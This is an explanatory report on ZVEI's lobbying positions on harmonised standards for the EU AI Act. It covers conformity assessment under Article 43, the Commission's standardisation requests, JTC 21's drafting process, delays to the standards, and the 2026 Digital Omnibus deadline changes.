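# ZVEI's positions on harmonised standards for the EU AI Act and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

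## ZVEI and the part that standards play in the AI Act

ZVEI, the trade association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, has lobbied since 2021 on the technical standards that accompany the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act places its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in certain products and listed sensitive uses such as recruitment and border control. These requirements are general. For example, a provider must give its system an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify a figure. ZVEI wants the missing detail to come from voluntary European standards, which the recognised standards bodies write with industry participation. It thinks the European Commission should write such specifications itself only as a fallback.

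ZVEI has more than 1,100 member companies, according to its *Comments on the proposals for a directive and a regulation* of August 2025. Its sector is the second largest industrial sector in Germany, with 900,000 employees there at the end of 2024 and a turnover of 220 billion euros that year. ZVEI is registered as R002101 in the German lobby register and as 94770746469-09 in the EU Transparency Register. In its German register entry on the AI Act, *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des AI Acts* (2024), ZVEI says it seeks uniform and unbureaucratic procedures and supports the work of standards committees. The entry also records a statement that ZVEI sent in May 2024 to members, groups and committees of the Bundestag and to two federal ministries.

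### How a standard acquires legal weight

The AI Act takes its structure from the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the EU's model for product law. ZVEI's *Call for Evidence*, a September 2025 submission on product law in general, traces the model to the "New Approach" of the 1980s and dates its present legal form to 2008. Under this model, legislators state what a product must achieve, and engineers in standards committees work out how to achieve it and how to test for it.

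The law sets essential requirements, and the Commission sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request identifying which of them the new standard should cover. Experts draft the text (for the AI Act, in a committee called JTC 21) and the standards bodies publish it. The Commission then reviews the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal of the EU. This listing gives the standard its legal effect, a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume a product that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts the product has to disprove its conformity. A manufacturer may meet the law in some other way, but then it has to show that its own solution complies.

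Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out the essential requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects. Eight closely follow these articles, and the other two are the provider's quality management system and conformity assessment. The list has no separate item for technical documentation, which Article 11 covers.

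Under Article 40, a provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to conform with the Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Following a listed standard on logging therefore creates no presumption that the provider meets the requirements on data quality. Each listed standard will include an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the Act, so that providers can see which requirements the presumption covers.

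The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment of the Act published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also requires the Commission to request standards, or other documents from the standards bodies, that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and existing product law at the same time. This would suit ZVEI's members, whose products often fall under several laws at once. But under the amendment's recitals, these joint documents are expected to build on standards already listed under the AI Act, so they can arrive only after those standards.

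### When a missing standard brings in a notified body

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under internal control, the provider does this alone, as a manufacturer does under Module A (internal production control) in general product law. The other route involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and the provider pays.

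Under Article 43 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the conformity assessment procedure depends on the kind of system, and so does the effect of a missing standard. A provider of a biometric system (remote identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition) that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications (technical specifications that the Commission adopts) exist, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not applied existing common specifications. If the Commission has listed a standard with a restriction, the notified body is involved only for the restricted part. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

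The remaining uses in Annex III of the Act include education, employment, credit scoring and the administration of justice. For these, the provider uses internal control whether or not a standard exists, so the maker of a recruitment tool never needs a notified body under this rule. Without a standard, however, the maker has no presumption of conformity. It has to decide for itself what counts as adequate human oversight of a hiring recommendation, and defend that decision if an authority disagrees.

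Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. An AI safety component of a product covered by one of these laws counts as high-risk only if that law requires third-party assessment of the product. For Section A, which includes the medical device regulations, the provider follows the procedure of the product law and adds the AI requirements to it. Some product laws allow a manufacturer to assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant product requirements. Article 43(3) preserves that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the AI requirements. If listed harmonised standards covered everything except logging, the manufacturer would need a notified body unless the Commission had adopted a common specification for logging.

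The 2026 amendment kept this condition but clarified that the presence of a high-risk AI system does not by itself require a manufacturer to choose third-party assessment.

| AI system | Listed standards cover every AI requirement | A standard is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | Notified body, unless the provider applies common specifications instead |
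| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Internal control | Internal control, without the presumption for the uncovered requirement |
| Section A product whose law allows self-assessment on the basis of standards | Self-assessment remains open if the manufacturer has also applied the product standards | Notified body, unless common specifications fill the gap |
| Section A product whose law always requires a notified body | Notified body | Notified body, with no common benchmark for the uncovered requirement |
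| Section B product, including machinery | Procedure of the product law | Procedure of the product law |

### A safety camera in a robot cell

An industrial robot might have an AI camera system that stops the arm when it recognises a person entering the robot's working area. The camera system is a safety component because it is intended to prevent injury. An AI system that only adjusted the arm's speed to save energy would not be a safety component unless its failure could endanger someone.

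Until July 2026, machinery was listed in Section A of Annex I, and the condition in Article 43(3) would have applied to this robot. The amendment moved machinery to Section B. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational health and safety and standardisation, describes this change as late and long contentious. Most of the AI Act, including Articles 9 to 15 and 43, no longer applies directly to the robot. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Whether the manufacturer needs a notified body now depends only on the Machinery Regulation, so a gap in the AI Act's standards cannot force it into third-party assessment through Article 43.

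The AI Act's standards still matter to the robot builder. Until the Commission lists AI standards under the Machinery Regulation itself, a system that follows the relevant standards listed under the AI Act is also presumed to conform with the new machinery requirements. If neither set of standards is ready, the builder must still meet those requirements but can't rely on a presumption of conformity.

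The old difficulty remains for products that stay in Section A. If the law for such a product allows self-assessment only when the manufacturer applies standards, the manufacturer can comply with every product standard and still need a notified body because the AI standard on human oversight is not yet available. Manufacturers of medical devices that already require a notified body do not need a new assessor when an AI standard is missing, but they and their assessor must agree on what the AI requirements mean without it.

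### What ZVEI's members have at stake

Many ZVEI members know this system from other products. In August 2021, four months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, ZVEI's *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der EU-Kommission für eine Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften* described the electrical industry as very experienced in applying NLF law. Such companies already have staff and procedures for risk assessment, testing and technical files. They can often extend those procedures to AI if there is a complete set of standards, but otherwise some of them have to pay an outside assessor and wait for its decision.

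ZVEI also defends self-assessment on principle. In its 2025 submission on the NLF, which does not deal with AI, it argues that manufacturers bear sole responsibility for their products in any case. It adds that Module A offers the same level of safety as assessment by a notified body, because both apply the same legal requirements and standards. ZVEI sees no conclusive evidence that certified products are generally safer, and says that certification adds costs and delays market entry.

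This reasoning is weakest where Article 43 requires a notified body because no standard exists. In those cases, the manufacturer and the assessor have no common standard to apply, but without the assessor, no one else would check the manufacturer's reading of "appropriate" accuracy before sale. Even where a standard exists, an outside assessor may catch a manufacturer that has misapplied it. ZVEI also cites no comparison of its own showing that the two groups of products are equally safe, so the lack of conclusive evidence gives little support to either side.

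ZVEI also asks that the use of Module A no longer depend on listing. A standard would only have to meet the broader definition in the EU's Standardisation Regulation, which covers any European standard that a standards body has adopted at the Commission's request. If applied to the AI Act, this change would let some manufacturers assess their own systems as soon as the standards bodies had finished their work, but they would be relying on a text that the Commission had not yet accepted as faithful to the law.

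### The position of August 2021

In its first response to the AI Act, ZVEI broadly supported the Act's design. It backed the use of the NLF and the risk-based approach, which confines the stricter requirements to high-risk systems. It also welcomed internal control for most Annex III uses. However, it warned against double certification, where a third party has to reassess an AI system that already bears the CE mark when a manufacturer builds it into a new product.

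ZVEI's main objection was that the proposal went well beyond the NLF by adding requirements on risk and quality management, logging, data governance and monitoring after sale. It argued that each addition needed a special justification because existing product law had proved effective. ZVEI considered manufacturers' existing risk analysis sufficient, and a separate AI quality management system unnecessary where an existing one, such as a system under the general standard ISO 9001, could serve the same purpose. It added that current law or the products' restricted functions already covered potential safety risks from AI inside products.

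EU legislators did not accept that last point. The recitals of the 2026 amendment list bias, unpredictable model behaviour and vulnerability to attack as risks specific to AI, which the Act addresses in addition to product law. But the law has moved in the direction ZVEI wanted on several narrower points. Providers may include the AI elements of quality management in the system they already run under product law. ZVEI had asked legislators to remove radio equipment from the product list because the law on such equipment requires third-party assessment only for matters such as the use of radio spectrum, not for safety. Radio equipment is still on the list, but since 2026 a third-party assessment requirement unrelated to health and safety no longer makes an AI system high-risk. ZVEI had also wanted compliance with future cybersecurity laws to count under the AI Act, and compliance with the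 Cyber Resilience Act now does under the amended Article 42.

ZVEI's clearest statement about the division between law and standards concerned Article 10, which covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. ZVEI wanted data governance requirements left entirely to standardisation so that they could keep pace with technical development. Failing that, it asked legislators to delete the requirement that data sets be "free of errors" and "complete". It argued that real data sets often have gaps, that developers sometimes need faulty data to test a system, and that even a flawless data set would not guarantee a safe and fair system.

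ZVEI's objection to absolute wording is strong. Its wish to move data governance out of the law entirely is harder to reconcile with the framework it was defending, in which a harmonised standard must build on a legal requirement. Without such a requirement in Article 10, following a data governance standard could not have created a presumption of conformity. Legislators kept quality criteria for data in the Act, and the Commission has requested a standard on the governance and quality of data sets to specify them in detail.

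## The Commission's request, the drafting committee, and DIN and DKE

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including data governance. The request, M/593, went to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies. They accepted it at the end of that month, according to Goschew (2023), who was recruiting AI experts for the consumer council of DIN, the German national standards body.

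### From M/593 to M/613

EU legislators were still negotiating the Act at the time, so the experts had to start from a draft law. In September 2024, a month after the final Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission announced a revised request in January 2025, in its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), and adopted it on 23 June as M/613, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new decision repealed and replaced the 2023 decision, although people commonly call it an amendment.

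The ten subjects stayed the same. The Commission rewrote the detailed requirements to match the final articles of the Act, and it now expressly asked for harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC must report every three months, including on how they have involved small companies and societal groups. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

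In M/613, the Commission asks for standards that make providers choose suitable accuracy metrics, declare them and measure them reliably. The request contains no performance figures. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats statistical accuracy as only one possible metric. The maker of a recruitment tool therefore shouldn't expect a single pass mark, although the drafters may define levels for particular kinds of system where this is justified.

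### What ZVEI wants from a request

In August 2021, ZVEI asked for standardisation requests to come in time. It made more detailed demands in December 2025 in its *Open public consultation on the proposal for a revision of regulation 1025/2012*. The paper concerns the EU's Standardisation Regulation and applies to all requests, not just those on AI. ZVEI wants the Commission to word requests clearly, settle most technical definitions at the request stage and separate product requirements from organisational ones. It wants the standards bodies to be free to choose the technical solutions within that framework. It also wants preliminary requests, so that experts can start work before the final request, and quick extensions that leave the content unchanged.

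ZVEI appears to have published no position on M/593 itself, though its October 2025 paper on Germany's AI Act implementation law mentions JTC 21 in connection with the delay to the standards (ZVEI, 2025). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, commented directly on the AI request. Its *Standardisation Request AI* welcomed the early start but objected to the exclusion of ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications. M/613 is still addressed only to CEN and CENELEC, but they must take ETSI's work into account where appropriate. ZVEI makes a similar, more general demand that all the European standards bodies contribute to requests on broad or converging technologies.

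The history of the AI request supports ZVEI's call for quick extensions. Nine months passed between the report of delays and the decision that set a new deadline. The Commission also had to align the request with the final Act, which required more than an extension, but it could have moved the deadline separately.

The case for preliminary requests is less clear. M/593 was close to what ZVEI proposes, because the Commission issued it during the negotiations. This gave the experts a head start, but the standards were still late and the Commission had to replace the request. ZVEI suggests that a preliminary request might contain only the basic requirements. This would reduce the risk of wasted work if legislators did not change them much.

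ZVEI wants to separate product requirements from organisational ones, which is difficult because the Act regulates both. Article 15 covers the system's accuracy, and Article 17 covers the provider's quality management. The Commission lists these as separate subjects, but it also tells the drafters to cover technical documentation, which describes the product, particularly in the quality management standard. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that one criterion in its checklist for reviewing finished standards is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. It is hard to see how a quality management standard could meet that criterion literally.

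Clear requests and technical freedom are also somewhat in tension. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements. A more prescriptive request might have revealed this disagreement earlier, but it would have left the experts with fewer choices.

### How JTC 21 drafts a standard

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021. Three years later, about 140 experts worked in it directly and more than 1,000 experts in 25 countries were involved overall, according to *Europäische KI-Normung* (2024), the slides of a webinar by the German standards organisations DIN and DKE.

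All the national standards bodies vote on whether to approve a new project. A task group within one of JTC 21's working groups then usually writes the text and seeks consensus. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, a stage known as the enquiry, and the working group deals with the comments. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard. In October 2025 their Technical Board allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive, as part of an effort to speed up the work.

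Working Group 2, for example, agreed unanimously on the draft quality management standard on 14 October 2025 and submitted it for an enquiry due to run until 22 January 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not vote or write the standards.

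The table below shows which groups handle the ten subjects. The German assignments date from July 2024 and could change from project to project.

| JTC 21 working group | Subjects of the request | Corresponding German group |
|---|---|---|
| WG 2, operational aspects | Risk management, quality management, conformity assessment | Basic standards and conformity |
| WG 3, engineering aspects | Data sets; specialised work on logging, accuracy and robustness | Data; language processing; applications |
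| WG 4, foundational and societal aspects | Logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness | Trustworthiness |
| WG 5, cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Applications and cybersecurity |

Working Group 1 is a strategic advisory group and does not draft the harmonised standards.

### How a German position reaches JTC 21

Germany takes part in JTC 21 through DIN and DKE, the German commission for electrical, electronic and information technologies. DKE belongs to both DIN and VDE, a technical association for electrical engineering. VDE is separate from ZVEI, which represents companies. Sebastian Hallensleben, then head of digitalisation and AI at VDE, chaired JTC 21 in mid-2024. His statements as chair are not ZVEI positions.

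DIN and DKE run a joint committee on AI, NA 043-01-42, which mirrors the European work. DIN names it as the responsible national committee for JTC 21's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, an informative guide to the coming standards. The committee agrees on a German position at national meetings, and its delegates present it at JTC 21's plenaries two or three times a year. Its experts also join the European working groups, which meet more often, and contribute their own views, although they have usually worked these out at national level.

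This arrangement is the national delegation principle that ZVEI defends. A ZVEI member that wants to change a draft can send an expert to the German committee or comment during the enquiry, but it has no vote of its own in JTC 21. DIN and DKE do not mention a role for ZVEI in the German committee. In its December 2025 paper, ZVEI does not mention a role in DKE either. The German committee's chair in July 2024, Peter Deussen, worked for Microsoft.

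Countries influence standards by drafting them as well as by voting. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, who led JTC 21's cybersecurity group, complained at the webinar that too few German experts were writing text, citing the German saying "wer schreibt, der bleibt" (roughly, "whoever writes, remains"). A company that waits for the enquiry can still object to a draft, but by then others have chosen the draft's structure and most of its wording.

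### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act

ZVEI wants closer alignment between European and international standards because its industry exports heavily. A manufacturer that can use one standard worldwide avoids designing and documenting its product differently for each market. In a December 2025 paper, ZVEI accepts that international standards cannot always take priority, but complains that "burdensome requirements" make it extremely difficult to base harmonised standards on them.

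In M/613, the Commission allows JTC 21 to use international standards from ISO and IEC only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and requirements. The main test case has been ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. Adopting it in Europe would have been convenient for many companies because consultants and auditors around the world already offered services based on it. But the Commission rejected it early on as a basis for compliance with Article 17.

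DIN/DKE gave three reasons for the mismatch:

- ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, whereas the Act needs standards that apply to a product.
- ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as uncertainty, whereas the Act combines the probability of harm with its severity.
- ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on good practice, whereas the Act needs measurable and enforceable requirements.

A company that sells a recruitment tool might treat an uncertain sales forecast as a risk to its objectives. The AI Act addresses harm to people, such as the tool wrongly rejecting qualified applicants. Because these concepts of risk differ, the company could manage its business risks well and still fail to protect applicants from that harm.

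JTC 21 decided to write European standards for quality and risk management that refer extensively to international ones. The German experts expected the risk management standard to follow much of ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices that deals with the harm a product may cause. The obstacle for ISO/IEC 42001 was therefore its subject and its idea of risk, which a lighter review procedure would not have changed.

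Even so, some in German industry still favoured the international management standards. In a May 2025 position paper, Bitkom (2025) wanted JTC 21 to build on ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management and on ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894 for risk management, instead of defining AI-specific systems. This resembles ZVEI's 2021 argument that an existing ISO 9001 system could be enough. ZVEI's December 2025 paper does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, so it leaves open how ZVEI would resolve the mismatch.

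JTC 21 does use international work elsewhere. ISO leads a project on logging, and the international AI committee leads one on evaluating the accuracy of language systems. But relying on international work can also cause delays. Hallensleben (2024), in *Europäischer Ansatz für Künstliche Intelligenz*, recommended adopting an international standard only when it was finished or nearly finished, because its timetable and content might change before then.

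### Quotas, tax support and the Ombudsman's inquiry

ZVEI rejects minimum quotas for stakeholder groups in technical committees. It argues that national delegation already gives everyone easy access and that financial support would do more to attract experts. It suggests, for example, tax incentives for companies, similar to research allowances, to increase European participation in international standards bodies, where it sees the number of experts from other regions rising rapidly.

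In July 2025 the civil society organisation Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It said that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It based its case partly on the 2016 *James Elliott* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

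The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a survey launched in March 2025. This is limited evidence against the claim of industry dominance. The results are on an internal platform that the public cannot access, and a headcount does not show who writes the drafts. The "independent" category may also include consultants with industry clients.

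In July 2024, DIN and DKE said that civil society organisations, universities and research institutes, the IT sector, consultancies and medical device makers dominated the discussion, and they appealed for companies from other industries to join. Large technology companies may therefore have a strong position in JTC 21 while much of manufacturing, including many companies like ZVEI's members, has little representation. A quota for "industry" as a whole would not correct that imbalance, because IT companies could fill it.

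Interest groups can also take part without national delegation, through four organisations that the EU recognises and funds. These represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation. The small business organisation leads JTC 21's Working Group 2, and the trade union organisation chairs its task group on inclusiveness. On average, the consumer organisation receives €1.37 million a year and the trade union organisation €366,000 for all their standardisation work, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process, and that they believe fragmented national participation weakens their influence in Europe. This counts against ZVEI's claim that national delegation makes access easy for everyone.

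ZVEI reasonably argues that a quota cannot produce experts who have the time and skill to write standards. But the remedy it gives as an example, a corporate tax incentive, would mainly help companies. A trade union or consumer group with little or no taxable profit would gain nothing from it, so grants would have to continue.

The Commission also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI providers whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason not to copy the conflict rules, but it doesn't rule out publishing who the experts work for. Under the current code of conduct, participants may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

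In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that important questions about transparency remained. In her letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court of Justice had required access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

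The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures, and she made several suggestions. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the membership list does not show the experts' employers.

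## Late standards and the AI Act's deadlines

JTC 21 finished none of the standards by the Commission's original deadline, and the delay eventually moved the Act's own deadlines. CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for a Council working party. Even that timetable was tight, because the Commission still had to review and list the standards in the roughly 15 months before the rules for Annex III uses were due to apply in August 2026.

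The secretariat attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the work, the time needed for consensus, and the large number of experts new to drafting standards. According to the newsletter that ETUC helps to produce, Commission officials at JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 blamed a shortage of technical expertise. M/613 replaced the original deadline with 31 August 2025, which also passed without a finished standard. The secretariat's slides give the replacement deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision.

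### The October 2025 shortcuts and the first listed standard

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two organisations' Technical Boards adopted in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. If JTC 21 skips the formal vote after a positive enquiry, it deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing as soon as the current one is published.

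Everyone can therefore still comment during the enquiry, but a valid objection might not change the first text that companies have to apply. Two months later, ZVEI called for accelerated procedures that keep the usual principles, including consensus and the involvement of all interested parties. Publishing a standard with unanswered comments is hard to reconcile with those principles, although ZVEI did not discuss JTC 21's measures in its paper.

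In December 2025 the drafts were at very different stages, according to the newsletter:

| Subject | Draft | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | prEN 18286 | In enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry expected from 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry expected from 11 February 2026 |
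| Detailed logging requirements | ISO/IEC DIS 24970 | In enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Working draft open for comment |
| Risk management | No number given | More than 400 requests for reconsideration under review |
| Conformity assessment | No number given | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Data sets and bias | No numbers given | Working drafts expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |
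| Cybersecurity | No number given | Redrafting after a review by the Commission |

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was finished first. The catalogue record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard does not seem to have used the shortcut. On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission then listed it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026. It appears to be the only AI Act standard listed so far.

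EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A manufacturer that needs standards to self-assess instead of using a notified body cannot rely on EN 18286, because Article 43 requires those standards to cover the requirements for the AI system itself, such as data quality and human oversight.

### From 36 months to 24 months after the standards

ZVEI first called for a fixed transition period of at least 36 months in *AI-Act* in June 2023, while legislators were still negotiating. At that point, the Commission and Parliament favoured 24 months and the Council 36.

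ZVEI argued that a delay in any part of the system could hold up the rest. Manufacturers had to build the requirements into products at the design stage. The Commission had to list the standards by the application date, and accreditation had to start early enough for testing bodies to assess products before then. ZVEI also said that accreditation bodies and market surveillance authorities were struggling to find AI specialists.

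The Act as adopted set a transition period of 36 months for AI in regulated products, from August 2024 to August 2027, and 24 months for Annex III uses. Both periods ran from the Act's entry into force, so every month of delay in JTC 21 reduced the time companies would have with a finished standard.

In June 2025, ZVEI changed its demand accordingly. Its paper *Verschlankung des AI Acts* estimated the delay at about two years and proposed that the Act's deadlines follow the publication of the harmonised standards, with 24 months for companies to implement them. ZVEI repeated the demand in July in *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* and in October in *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*, a response to Germany's draft implementing law.

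It is not clear when the 24 months would start. The June and July papers refer to the "publication" of the standards and the October paper to their "availability". Either word could mean the day the standards bodies release the text or the day the Commission lists it, up to a year later. ZVEI also doesn't explain whether each standard would start its own period. If a single period for the whole Act began only with the last standard, a delay to the standard on data sets would also postpone the duty to keep logs.

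ZVEI calls 24 months realistic but does not show how it arrived at the figure. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives some support for it. The article discusses a study that interviewed 23 leading European AI providers. It reports that implementing a single standard realistically takes 6 to 12 months and that CEN and CENELEC were considering about 35 standards. These numbers can't simply be multiplied, because a provider would not need every standard and could work on several at once, but they do suggest that one year would be short for a small company. The interviewees, like ZVEI's members, would benefit from a longer period.

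In its December 2025 paper on standardisation in general, ZVEI considered 12 months sufficient for other products after minor changes to an existing standard, but wanted up to 48 months where a revision forces complex design changes. A uniform 24 months for AI would be too long for some standards and too short for others.

### The member survey

To support its case, ZVEI's June 2025 paper cites a survey of member companies in which 85% said the AI Act in its present form did not increase competitiveness, and 65% did not yet know how they would implement the requirements. Only 30% agreed that the Act increased legal certainty. The July paper repeats the first two figures.

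Neither paper gives the number of companies that answered, the response rate, the date of the survey or the exact questions, so it is impossible to tell whether the answers represent ZVEI's more than 1,100 members or mainly those that were already worried about the Act. The 85% figure is also weaker than it may look, because a company that expects no effect on competitiveness would agree with the statement.

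The 65% figure is more directly relevant to the deadlines. It is plausible, since no draft for the Act had reached the enquiry stage by June 2025. But missing standards were not the only possible cause. ZVEI complained in the same paper that many companies still did not know whether their products counted as high-risk, which a technical standard would not have settled.

### Temporary use of Module A

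If legislators would not link the deadlines to the standards, ZVEI wanted manufacturers to be able to use Module A until the standards arrived. In June 2025, it argued that a missing standard makes a notified body mandatory, and that this would cause a sudden rise in requests that notified bodies could hardly plan for.

Under Article 43, this is true only for biometric systems and for products covered by laws that allow self-assessment only on the basis of standards. Some of ZVEI's members make such products, but ZVEI does not estimate how many do.

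For those companies, the concern about capacity is reasonable. In October 2025, ZVEI noted that Germany's draft law set no binding timetable for the necessary designations, and pointed to the shortage of assessors under the Medical Device Regulation. Temporary Module A would have shortened the queue, but because it would not have created a presumption of conformity, manufacturers would have remained just as unsure of what the Act required.

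Legislators did not adopt it. Instead, for 18 months from 27 July 2026, the 2026 amendment allows notified bodies that already work under the product laws in Section A to also assess AI systems, under certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The rules for these products apply only from August 2028, so the arrangement helps manufacturers that want an early assessment more than those that wait until the deadline.

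### Fixed dates in the Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the Commission took up the principle behind ZVEI's main demand when it proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

The amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union postpones the rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products covered by Annex I to 2 August 2028. Its recitals list late standards, missing guidance and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same two dates from the new Article 113. The amendment entered into force six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026.

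Providers of Annex III systems now have 40 months from August 2024 to comply, and manufacturers of Annex I products have 48. Both periods are longer than the 36 months ZVEI wanted in 2023, but both are shorter than 24 months when counted from the listing of the standards. The next table applies ZVEI's formula to EN 18286 and to two hypothetical listing dates.

| Standard listed on | ZVEI's date (24 months later) | Time until 2 December 2027 | Time until 2 August 2028 |
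|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2026 (EN 18286) | 14 October 2028 | 13½ months | 21½ months |
| 1 April 2027 (example) | 1 April 2029 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 1 October 2027 (example) | 1 October 2029 | 2 months | 10 months |

For EN 18286, the legal deadline for products falls only ten weeks before the one ZVEI wants. If the 24 months ran from the standard's publication in July 2026 instead of its listing, they would end just before the legal deadline of 2 August 2028, and the law would fully meet ZVEI's demand for this standard. The gap is much larger for Annex III uses and grows with every month that the remaining standards are late. To give companies 24 months with a listed standard, the Commission would have had to list it by December 2025 for Annex III uses or by August 2026 for products.

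Manufacturers also benefit from a grace period. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of an AI system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This would cover a device first sold in July 2028, for example, and is valuable to an industry that makes the same product for years.

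### Machinery and ZVEI's response

By the time of the negotiations, ZVEI wanted more than a postponement. Its April 2026 paper, *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*, called for moving all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that AI requirements would apply to products only through those laws. The paper counted 13 such laws and named 48 trade associations that supported the move. Parliament had adopted the same position in March.

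The negotiations broke down over this question at the end of April. The compromise reached in early May moved only machinery to Section B. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already offers equivalent protection, and may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases.

ZVEI does not appear to have published a response to the final text. In April it warned that, without the move to Section B, the lack of standards and notified bodies would only be postponed. By that reasoning, the final text gives robot builders what ZVEI wanted but only delays the problem for makers of medical devices.

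Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise machinery manufacturers to carry out risk assessments using current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

### The case against waiting

The postponement delays safeguards for the people the Act protects, such as job applicants rejected by a recruitment tool. The Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight will apply to these tools 16 months later than originally planned, and the grace period will exempt some of them for even longer.

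Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned that machines would escape AI oversight even though their failure could injure people. BEUC also objected that the Commission could later remove more AI systems from the Act's scope without a new legislative procedure. The final text is meant to limit both risks. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and it may limit the AI Act's duties for other products only if the overall level of protection does not fall. Whether these safeguards work will depend on decisions the Commission has yet to make.

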